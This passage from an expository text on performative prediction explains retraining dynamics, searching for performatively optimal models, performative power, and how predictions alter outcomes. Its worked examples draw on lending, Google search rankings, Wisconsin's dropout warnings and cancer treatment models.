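| After 1 refit | 0.06 | 626 |
| After 2 refits | 0.17 | 8.4 |
| After 3 refits | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| After 100 refits | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 refits | 0.49 | 1.96 |
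| Robust rule, no refits | 0.50 | 1.94 |

The first refit put almost no weight on the easiest behaviour but large weights on the other two, which people then gamed. The simulation's settings imply that paying everyone the same amount would give an error of about 10, so the first two releases were far worse than having no model. Most of the excess error was gone by the third refit, and the remaining refits brought much smaller gains. A thousand refits would take 83 years at one a month.

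When the researchers built the robust rule using cost estimates that were double the true costs and ignored links between behaviours, its error was 10.8. The first refit reduced the error to 4.4, and the second reduced it to 2.5. A lender with only rough cost estimates could therefore avoid the worst releases by starting with a robust rule and retraining it.

Björkegren and colleagues chose this simulation to show how standard methods can fail, so the size of the early errors isn't typical. But the simulated institution had advantages a lender wouldn't have. Before each refit, it saw everyone's full response and the correct payment for each person, and nothing else changed.

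### Reusing old data

When the institution in this simulation used only the latest data, its rule never settled and kept alternating between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to game. A high weight led people to game that behaviour, so the next refit gave it a low weight. People then stopped gaming it, which made it a good predictor again.

The savings example shows what older data can do:

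| Response | Data used for each refit | Releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = −1.2 | Latest only | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Ever wider swings |
| ε = −1.2 | Average of last two | 0, 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6 | Settles at about 4.5 |
| ε = −1.2 | All | 0, 10, 4, 4.4, 4.5 | Settles at about 4.5 |
| ε = 0.5 | Latest only | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | Reaches 20 quickly |
| ε = 0.5 | All | 0, 10, 12.5, 13.8, 14.5 | Reaches 20 slowly |

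Refitting on data from all releases, rather than only the latest, steadies a model that keeps overshooting. It also slows a model that was already moving toward the stable value, because data from early, bad releases stay in the average. With ε = 0.5, getting within 1 of the stable value takes five refits on the latest data but about 130 on all the data. With ε = 1.2, the model's value keeps climbing under averaging, but more slowly.

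Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study this approach in general in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. They fit each new model to a weighted mix of the data from past releases. This method has the same stable models as ordinary retraining, because once the model stops changing, every release produces the same data.

They first proved that the convergence rates for ordinary retraining are *tight*, meaning that on some problems retraining converges no faster than the guarantee. This holds for the theorem by Perdomo and colleagues and for their own improved version of the neural network theorem, which requires √ε M/γ to be below 1. They then proved that averaging the data from the last two releases raises this limit to 2/√3 (about 1.155) when C is close to 1, a gain they call modest. The proof works for any number of past releases, but two gave the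 best guarantee. In their experiments on standard test problems, using old data also made retraining converge faster.

### How often to release

So far, the lender has seen everyone's response before refitting. In practice, applicants arrive one at a time, and the lender has to decide after each one whether to release an updated model or wait for more data. Perdomo and colleagues also gave a guarantee for retraining on samples, but the number of applicants it required for each release grew exponentially with the number of features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this requirement by using *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the model slightly after each example. They compare two schedules:

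- *Greedy deploy* releases the model after every adjustment.
- *Lazy deploy* makes many adjustments using data from the same release, then releases the result. The number of applicants it waits for grows in proportion to k^α, where k counts the releases so far.

Both converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β. For greedy deploy, people's response effectively reduces the curvature of the loss from γ to γ − εβ, and the number of releases needed grows with 1/(γ − εβ)². In the savings example, other things being equal, greedy deploy needs four times as many releases when ε = 0.5 as when nobody responds, and a hundred times as many when ε = 0.9.

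Ignoring constants, these are the numbers their bounds give for reducing the average squared distance from the stable model to 0.0001:

| Schedule | Releases | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Waiting longer between releases reduces the number of releases but requires more applicants. The constants also matter, and they grow as ε approaches the limit. In experiments on the average-prediction problem, greedy deploy did better when people responded weakly. Lazy deploy did better when they responded strongly, because each greedy release then shifts the data before the model has adjusted to the previous shift. The same pattern appeared in the credit simulator, where greedy deploy was better at ε = 0.001, but lazy deploy was far better at ε = 100 and improved further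 with longer waits.

A lender has other reasons to wait. It doesn't learn whether a borrower has repaid until months after making the loan, so it can't update the model after each applicant. Greedy deploy also assumes that the next applicant responds to the very latest model, which is unlikely if news of a release takes weeks to spread. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add that every release forces people to adapt again, and that releases are often technically difficult.

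Environmental drift makes both schedules less reliable because it moves the stable model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) measures how far each schedule falls behind a moving stable model over time. Its guarantee for greedy deploy requires the movements to shrink toward zero quickly, and its bound for lazy deploy grows with the total movement. If a changing economy keeps moving the stable model by the same amount each month, neither result guarantees that the lender will catch up.

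### When stable models are hard to find

If retraining fails, another method might still find a stable model, but probably no method can do so efficiently on every problem once ρ = εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is then *PPAD-complete*, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows an efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem.

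The proof uses a simple retraining problem in which the loss is squared and releasing θ moves everyone's data to g(θ), so refitting returns g(θ). A stable model is then a solution of θ = g(θ), and a suitable choice of g can turn a hard equilibrium problem into a retraining problem. The result holds even if g is linear, as in the savings example. Such a problem is easy to solve with one parameter, but with many parameters, each confined to a range, the stable model may have some of them at their limits, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with their number.

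The difficulty starts at a value of ρ above 1 that depends on the precision required. For an error tolerance of 0.001, the proof covers problems with ρ no higher than about 1.07. When ρ is very close to 1, retraining can fail but other methods still work. One of these, Halpern iteration, pulls each refit part of the way back towards the starting model and works even when ρ is exactly 1.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove a second result, which matters more to a lender that doesn't know how people will respond. If the lender can learn only by releasing a model and refitting it to the data that follow, then in the worst case any method needs a number of releases that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computing. More computing power wouldn't help, because the lender lacks information about how people respond.

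These results are about the hardest problems. A problem can be far above the limit and still be easy, as the credit simulator shows. We would need data on real applicants to tell whether they are more like the simulator or the worst case.

Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the most accurate rule in strategic classification is NP-hard. An institution might instead settle for a *strategic local optimum*, a rule that it can't improve by changing its decision on any single profile. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that finding even this is *PLS-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems with no known efficient solution. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that moving any single point doesn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups. An institution could improve its rule one decision at a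 time until no single change helped, but this might take an impractical number of steps. The result holds even if the institution knows who is qualified and what it costs people to change their profiles.

They did not determine how hard it is to find a *stable* rule in ordinary strategic classification. The problem is PPAD-hard if the institution can also influence the cost of gaming, for instance through audits and penalties, and must choose from a fixed list of rules. They suspect it may be easier without that influence, because applicants' best responses have more structure than an arbitrary distribution map.

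## Searching for the model with the lowest loss after release

Even if retraining settles on a stable model, a different model might do better once released. The *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest performative risk PR(θ), the average loss on the data that a model's own release produces:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A lender can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how well each other model would do on the data its own release would produce.

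### A model that gains by exaggerating

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which also works as a lending example. Half of a lender's borrowers have a feature x = +1, such as a steady job, and the other half have x = −1. The model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability 0.5 + θx. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because borrowers who are rated more likely to repay get lower interest rates, so the true repayment rate is 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.25θ)x.

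If p is the true rate and q the prediction, the average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part comes from randomness that no prediction could remove, and the second from predicting the wrong rate. In this example, they add up to

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ².

| θ | Prediction for x = +1 | True rate for x = +1 | Loss from randomness | Loss from wrong rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
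| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The stable model predicts both groups' rates exactly. The optimal model predicts 70% for one group and 30% for the other, when the true rates are 65% and 35%. However, these more extreme predictions push the groups' true rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the errors in the predicted rates raise it.

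The lender can't learn this from the stable model's data. On those data, θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.2367, so it looks worse than the model already in use. The same data could come from another town, where nobody responds to predictions and the rate is always 0.5 + 0.133x. In that town, the stable model is also the optimal model. Because the stable model produces exactly the same data in both towns, the lender can't tell which town it is in, however much of these data it collects.

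A lender that found the optimal model, θ = 0.2, by luck would probably abandon it. Refitting on the data from that model gives θ = 0.15 and appears to reduce the loss from 0.2300 to 0.2275. Once released, the new model has a loss of 0.2313, and further refits bring θ back to 0.133.

### When retraining finds the worst model

The optimal model's advantage in this example is only about 1%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data move, ε is the sensitivity and γ is the curvature of the loss. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be useful, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available.

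*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives a simple case in which the true rate is 0.5 + εθx, so x predicts nothing until the lender starts using it. The performative risk is then 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ². If ε = 0.75, the response is weak enough to meet the condition that guarantees retraining will converge. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to θ = 0. The lender then predicts 50% for everyone, with a loss of 0.25, the highest performative risk of any model. If the lender can choose any θ from −0.5 to 0.5, setting θ = 0.5 would halve the loss to 0.125.

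Perdomo proved that a predictor can pass every calibration test on the data it produces and still have the highest performative risk.

### Small trial changes

The lender can't use gradient descent on the performative risk without the distribution map, because it needs to calculate how the data change with each parameter. It can instead release slightly different models and compare their losses, an approach called *derivative-free optimisation*. In the two-group example, θ = 0.14 has a performative risk of 0.2318 and θ = 0.16 has 0.2308, so the lender should raise θ.

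Searching downhill reliably leads to the model with the lowest loss after release if the performative risk is convex. A convex loss doesn't guarantee this, so Miller and colleagues add a condition called *mixture dominance*. It requires that when a lender releases the average of two models, any fixed model does at least as well on the resulting data as on a mixture of the data from the two. The performative risk then has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, where β is the same constant as in the condition for retraining, so it is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β). This is half the limit for retraining. In the two-group example, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 0.5, which is above the actual ε of 0.25.

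For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex however strongly people respond. In the earlier savings example, average savings are 10 + 1.2θ, where θ is the published forecast, and retraining raises the forecast to the upper limit of 100. The squared error, (10 + 0.2θ)², is convex, and if the lender can publish any figure from 0 to 100, it is lowest at 0. The forecast is 10 too low there and 30 too low at 100. A lender that started at 100 and kept making small changes that reduced the error would reach 0.

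However, this search requires a lot of data. In the two-group example, the lender would need about 170,000 borrowers under each model for the difference in loss between θ = 0.14 and θ = 0.16 to be twice its standard error. In general, Miller and colleagues report that derivative-free methods need about d²/Δ² observations to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters.

### Ruling out models without releasing them

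If the performative risk is not convex, small changes can leave the lender stuck in a shallow dip, so it has to explore more widely. *Bandit* algorithms, named after slot machines, are designed for choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown until someone tries them. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, adapt them to this problem. They note that releasing a model reveals more than its own loss. It also produces data on which the lender can test every other model, and the only remaining uncertainty is how far the data would move if the lender released a different one. This gives the bound

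|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

Suppose the lender in the two-group example is considering values of θ from 0 to 0.5, for which L = 1, and knows that ε = 0.25. So far it has released only the stable model, which has a loss of 0.232. On the resulting data, θ′ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.367. People's response could change this by at most 0.092, so the model's performative risk is at least 0.275. This is higher than the stable model's loss, so the lender can discard θ′ = 0.5 without releasing it. The same calculation rules out every θ above 0.383. For θ′ = 0.2, the performative risk is between 0.220 and 0.253, so it could be lower than 0.232 and the model is still worth trying.

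The full algorithm covers the remaining models with a coarse grid and releases the grid points one at a time, discarding any models that the bounds rule out. It then repeats this with a finer grid and more data for each release. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure its performance by *regret*, the total excess loss compared with using the optimal model from the start. After T releases, the regret grows no faster than

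√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is at most the number of parameters, and can be smaller if few models are close to optimal. If nobody responds, ε is zero and only √T remains.

When people do respond, the guarantee weakens as d grows. The final model's excess loss shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many releases, which is 8 times as many when d = 1 and 4,096 when d = 10. The algorithm also needs a value for ε in advance, and a lender that underestimates ε may discard the best model.

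### Fitting a model of the response

The lender can reduce the number of trials by assuming a particular form for the response. If it assumes that repayment rates in the two-group example change linearly with θ, it can release θ = 0 and θ = 0.4 to 10,000 borrowers each. It will see rates of about 60% and 70% in the group with x = +1 and can calculate that ε is about 0.25. Its estimate of the optimal θ will typically be within about 0.01 of 0.2.

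Miller and colleagues do this for any number of parameters. Their *two-stage* method assumes that each data point shifts by μθ, where μ is an unknown grid of numbers. It first releases random models and uses least squares to estimate μ. Then it collects data with θ set to zero, adds the estimated shift for each candidate model, and chooses the model with the lowest simulated loss. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, this takes about d/Δ observations. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 observations when d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, compared with a million for derivative-free methods.

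In tests in the credit simulator used to study retraining, both approaches found more accurate models than retraining did when borrowers responded weakly. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method was still improving after a million. When borrowers responded strongly, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate, but the derivative-free method never reached useful accuracy. However, the simulated borrowers responded in exactly the way the two-stage method assumes.

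Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when the assumed form is wrong. They prove that

PR(chosen model) − PR(optimal model) ≤ 2(M + S).

M is the largest error in the response model's estimate of any candidate's performative risk that would remain with unlimited data. S is the error from a limited sample, and for a broad class of problems it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

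A wrong model can still be useful, as a version of one of their examples shows. A forecaster publishes θ as the probability that an event will happen, and the true probability becomes 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ². The forecaster wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, tries many random values of θ between 0 and 1, and estimates β to be 0.325.

| Forecast | θ | True probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
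| Stable | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Best according to the wrong model | 0.964 | 0.875 | 0.117 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.100 |

The wrong model achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement over the stable forecast. Its excess risk is 0.017, while the theorem's upper bound is 0.15. The bound can be just as loose when some people behave unpredictably. If the model correctly describes 95% of the population and losses are between 0 and 1, the bound on excess risk is 0.2.

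In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the plug-in method quickly approached the lowest possible risk when its response model was right. When the model was wrong, the method's risk levelled off above that minimum, however much data it had. They acknowledge that their approach may be of limited use to someone who knows very little about how people respond.

| Method | Main assumption | To halve the excess loss |
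|---|---|---|
| Small trial changes | The performative risk is convex | 4 times the data |
| Bandit exploration | A known limit on how far the data move | Up to 2^(d+2) times the releases |
| Fitted response model | The response has roughly the assumed form | 4 times the data, until the model's own error dominates |

### Learning from applicants one at a time

*Online strategic classification* applies this kind of search to people who best respond to a classifier. The institution announces a rule, an applicant responds, and the institution can change the rule before the next applicant arrives. The benchmark for the institution's results is what the best fixed rule would have achieved, given how applicants would have responded to it.

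As Miller and colleagues explain, Dong and colleagues proved in 2018 that the institution's loss is convex under specific assumptions about applicants' aims and costs. The institution can then find the best rule by making small trial changes. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed another method in 2020. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that both methods need much less exploration than their own because both assume more, such as a linear classifier or a convex risk. A 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes the same divide between research on strategic classification, which starts from what people want, and performative prediction, which assumes that their response is smooth.

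Some such structure seems hard to avoid, given Anagnostides and colleagues' 2026 result that even finding a stable model can take exponentially many releases.

Lenders also see only whether the people they accept repay. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, people who score above 5 are qualified, and anyone will raise their score by up to 2 points to be accepted. For cut-offs from 2 to 10, the error rate is |cut-off − 7|/10, which is convex, so a lender that could measure it should be able to reach the best cut-off, 7, through small trial changes. With a cut-off of 6, some borrowers default, so the lender knows the cut-off is too low. But with a cut-off of 8, every borrower repays, and the lender never learns that the people it refused with original scores between 5 and 6 would have repaid too. To find out, it has to lower the cut-off from time to time or lend to some applicants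 it would normally refuse.

### Learning and steering

If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on the current population, and reducing it is ordinary *learning*. The part in brackets is the change in loss from moving the population, and reducing it is *steering*.

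In the two-group example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one increases the first part by 0.0044, but steering reduces the loss by 0.0067, so the whole net gain comes from steering.

The same is true of a lender that defends itself against gaming. In the example with evenly spread scores, raising the published cut-off from 5 to 7 would leave the error rate at 20% if nobody responded. The rate falls to zero only because qualified people with scores between 5 and 7 make an effort they didn't have to make before.

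*Performative power* measures how far a firm can move people:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is person u's current data or behaviour, z_f(u) is what that would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is a chosen measure of the difference. In the two-group example, a lender that uses the stable model and could switch to any θ from 0 to 0.5 has a performative power of about 0.09. Switching to θ = 0.5 would raise one group's repayment rate by 9 percentage points and lower the other's by the same amount.

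Under certain smoothness conditions, performative power (P) limits how much a firm can gain from steering. A firm that already has the model that best fits current data can gain at most a fixed multiple of P by switching to the optimal model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a seller too small to influence the market price. They also describe a simple economic model in which a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces that power to zero.

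### How far search rankings move clicks

Outside researchers usually can't change a company's algorithm, but they can change what its users see. Mendler-Dünner and two colleagues did this with Google Search in 2024, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search. They collected more than 70,000 searches by 85 people over three months.

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic report that one rearrangement reduced clicks on the top result by 44% and another by 63%. For searches where Google itself had included a box, such as a box of shopping results, the reductions were 44% and 66%. Moving a result down and also adding content above it reduced clicks more than either change alone.

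These figures are lower bounds on Google's performative power over the people in the study, since Google could also make other changes. Extending them to all users assumes that people's clicks don't influence each other, which is reasonable over a short period. It also assumes that the 85 people who agreed to install the extension click like everyone else, which is less certain. The study can't show whether users would eventually look further down the page or switch to another search engine.

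Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how an investigator could use such figures in a competition case about a price-comparison website. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those visits happen when the site is one of the top two results. If the effect is 66% for the top result and a fifth less, about 53%, for the second, then 53% is a cautious average. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the visits from search engines. The 80% is close to a figure from the European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service, but the 70% is an assumption.

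Results from one service may not apply to another. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic cite an earlier study of Google's search advertisements, in which appearing second instead of first reduced an ad's clicks by only 21%. All these studies measure what a company could do, but they do not show that it has used this power to make its predictions more accurate.

### Should an institution aim for the optimal model?

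One argument for searching is that a lender that doesn't search still steers borrowers. In the two-group example, the groups' repayment rates would be 60% and 40% with θ = 0, but the stable model moves them apart, to about 63% and 37%. Retraining gives the lender no reason to consider whether it wants this effect.

Searching for the optimal model also lets an institution include wider aims in its loss. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender could add a penalty for high default rates. The penalty would not affect retraining, because each refit holds the data fixed, which makes the penalty the same for every model.

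In the savings example, if average savings are 10 + 0.5θ when the lender forecasts θ, retraining leads to a forecast of 20, which is correct. Suppose the lender wants average savings of 25, and cares equally about the squared error of its forecast and the squared distance of average savings from this target. The best forecast is then 25, which raises average savings from 20 to 22.5, but only because the lender publishes a figure that it knows is 2.5 too high.

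The main argument against pursuing the lowest loss is that it rewards making people predictable, even if this makes them worse off. In the example where ε = 0.75, θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5 give the lender the same performative risk, although one leads 87.5% of the first group and 12.5% of the second to repay, and the other does the reverse.

Miller and colleagues give a starker example, in which people's average result equals the model's prediction, and their results vary more when the prediction is higher. Every model is then stable, but the optimal one predicts zero for everyone. If the results were exam marks, a school could achieve perfect accuracy by predicting zero for every pupil, because every pupil would then score zero.

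The search also affects people, because the lender has to try models on real applicants without knowing whether they will work well. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic list safe exploration as an open problem and ask whether researchers should aim for something other than optimality. A fitted response model reduces the number of trials, but Lin and Zrnic warn that it may be too coarse to represent some demographic groups properly.

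An institution with little performative power can gain little by steering people, so the case for looking beyond a model that fits current data well is strongest where the institution has the most power over people. Before releasing a new model, a powerful institution can estimate how much of the expected gain comes from steering and which way the model would push each group. In the two-group example, the optimal model reduces the lender's loss by 1% but raises the default rate in the group with x = −1 by 1.7 percentage points.

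## When the prediction changes the outcome itself

Under outcome performativity, people's features x stay the same but their outcomes Y depend partly on the prediction ŷ, as when a high risk score raises a borrower's interest rate. To compare models, the lender needs to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if the lender gives them the prediction ŷ. The "do" means that the lender sets the prediction. People who happened to receive ŷ in the past may differ from others in ways that also affect their outcomes.

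### Why a warning that works looks wrong

Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. A faulty model puts their risk at 30%, so the lender charges them more, and the higher payments push the default rate up to 30%. This prediction is *self-fulfilling*, and the lender's records make the model look exactly right.

Suppose a school's model correctly gives each of 100 pupils a 40% risk of dropping out. The school tutors them in response, and only 15 drop out, which makes the prediction *self-negating*.

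| | Predicted risk | Risk without the decision | Actual rate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers charged more | 30% | 20% | 30% | None |
| Pupils given tutoring | 40% | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

The model that did harm looks more accurate in the records. If the tutoring had been useless, 40 pupils would have dropped out and the school's model would have looked perfect too. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering people towards better ones. Comparing error rates between groups can mislead for the same reason if one group gets more help than another.

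Retraining can undo the benefit. A model fitted to the new records would predict a 15% dropout risk for similar pupils, so the school would stop tutoring them and their dropout rate would return to 40%.

### Using past predictions as an input

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, suggest recording each prediction with the person's features and outcome. The institution then trains a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the prediction. Before releasing a new scoring model, it can feed the new scores and people's features into the second model to estimate the resulting outcomes.

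Ignoring the old predictions can add error after a new release. Suppose the outcome is g(x) + αŷ, where ŷ is the prediction and α is the strength of its effect. A model that fits the old data as well as possible without using ŷ will have an extra average squared error after a new release, equal to α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions typically differ by 0.2, this adds errors of about 0.1.

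However, recording the predictions may not be enough. Let x be an applicant's debt, in suitable units, and suppose the lender's score is always ŷ = 2x. The true default risk is x + 0.5ŷ, so in the lender's records it always equals 2x. Three explanations fit these records perfectly, but they disagree about what will happen if the lender switches to the score ŷ = x:

| Explanation | Fits the old records? | Forecast under the new score |
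|---|---|---|
| Risk = 2x (the score has no effect) | Yes | 2x |
| Risk = ŷ (only the score matters) | Yes | x |
| Risk = x + 0.5ŷ (the truth) | Yes | 1.5x |

More records wouldn't help, because everyone with the same debt got the same score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of any such deterministic score can't be identified without further assumptions. They also describe three situations in which an institution can identify it.

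If the old scores contained some randomness, people with the same debt got different scores, and the lender can compare their outcomes. It can then forecast the effect of any score the old system might have given a person. Some institutions already add noise to predictions to protect privacy, but a lender that assigned interest rates at random would probably break lending regulations.

If the old predictions were discrete, such as "high rate" and "low rate", the lender can look for a jump in defaults at the cut-off. Debt itself should affect defaults smoothly, so a jump is evidence that the rate affects them too. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the lender has to assume that the effects of debt and of the rate add together without interacting.

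The old score may also have been more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. If the score is x + x² and debt's own effect is a straight line, any curve in the default risk must come from the score. This is the most fragile of the three, because if the true risk is x + x² and the score has no effect, a second model that allows only straight lines will attribute the entire risk to the score. The mistake can't be detected from the old records, since both explanations fit them perfectly.

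Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on American census data with simulated effects of predictions on income. When the old predictions came from a deterministic linear model, including them made forecasts worse. When the old predictions were even slightly noisy, or were rounded or more complex, including them made forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new release. With only 5,000 records, though, errors grew as the new model differed more from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing models gradually. The method assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

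### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows how hard it is to measure such effects in practice. It used more than 40 features, such as test scores, attendance and family income, to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade and whose later outcomes were known.

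The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But its predicted chances of graduation were much too low. White pupils with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. If help worked, pupils would graduate more often than predicted, but the gap is far larger than any effect the study found. Non-White pupils with the same 80% graduation rate had predicted chances of about 60%, so a school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached White pupils before equally at-risk non-White pupils.

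Perdomo and colleagues estimated the labels' effect with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and below a cut-off. The software added a margin of about 3 percentage points to each pupil's score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 78.5%. Pupils at 78.4% and 78.6% are practically identical, so a gap in their graduation rates would suggest that the label had an effect. Scores did not bunch at the cut-off, and pupils on either side had similar characteristics. A similar rule separated low from moderate risk.

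| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But both intervals include zero. When the researchers doubled the range of scores around the high-risk cut-off, the estimate fell to 2.4 points, and its interval still included zero.

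The design also measures only the effect of the label. If counsellors looked at the scores themselves, they would have treated pupils just above and just below the cut-off alike, and the system could have helped both groups without creating a gap between them. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tried predicting from predictions, which meant adding the system's scores and labels to the pupils' features when forecasting graduation. This barely improved the forecasts, raising the share of variation explained from 18.3% to 18.4%. The warnings may have had no effect, or the scores may not have been random enough to detect one, since the only randomness came from small differences between each year's model.

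Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings, which could explain a weak effect. The state recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state didn't prescribe how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. The data therefore can't show whether pupils got help that didn't work or no help at all. A 2014 randomised trial of another warning system in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

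Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the first model and 68% for the second. If help raises any such pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, choosing whom to help with either model produces the same number of extra graduates.

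That conclusion assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Out of 1,000 pupils, using the individual scores would identify 390 who wouldn't graduate on time, compared with 320 using the school-level model. If help instead enabled one in eight of these pupils to graduate on time, there would be about 49 extra graduates with the individual scores and 40 with the school-level model. But the pupils chosen using the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help.

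The school-level model misses struggling pupils in successful schools, but it suggests remedies such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this makes it much more useful for raising graduation rates. The model works because Wisconsin is so segregated, with five of its more than 500 high schools accounting for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it would also work in places such as New York City.

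### An accurate model that harms patients

The Wisconsin system gave priority to people with poor prospects. Doctors sometimes do the opposite, reserving a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how an accurate model can then harm patients and still pass a standard check after its release.

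Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the results might be:

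| | Slow-growing: survive 6 months | Fast-growing: survive 6 months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release (everyone treated) | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After release (only slow-growing treated) | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prognosis from the model than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises here because 20 more patients die, all of whom the model had given a poor prognosis.

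The formal result covers a single yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, a new rule that treats only one of the two groups, and an unchanged mix of patients. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the change in AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse:

| Who gets treatment after release | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
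| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, a drug that prevents heart attacks in high-risk patients brings their heart attack rate closer to everyone else's. The model's AUC falls, and a hospital that judged it by AUC might withdraw it even though it helped patients. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. A model's accuracy on old data made no difference to whether it did harm.

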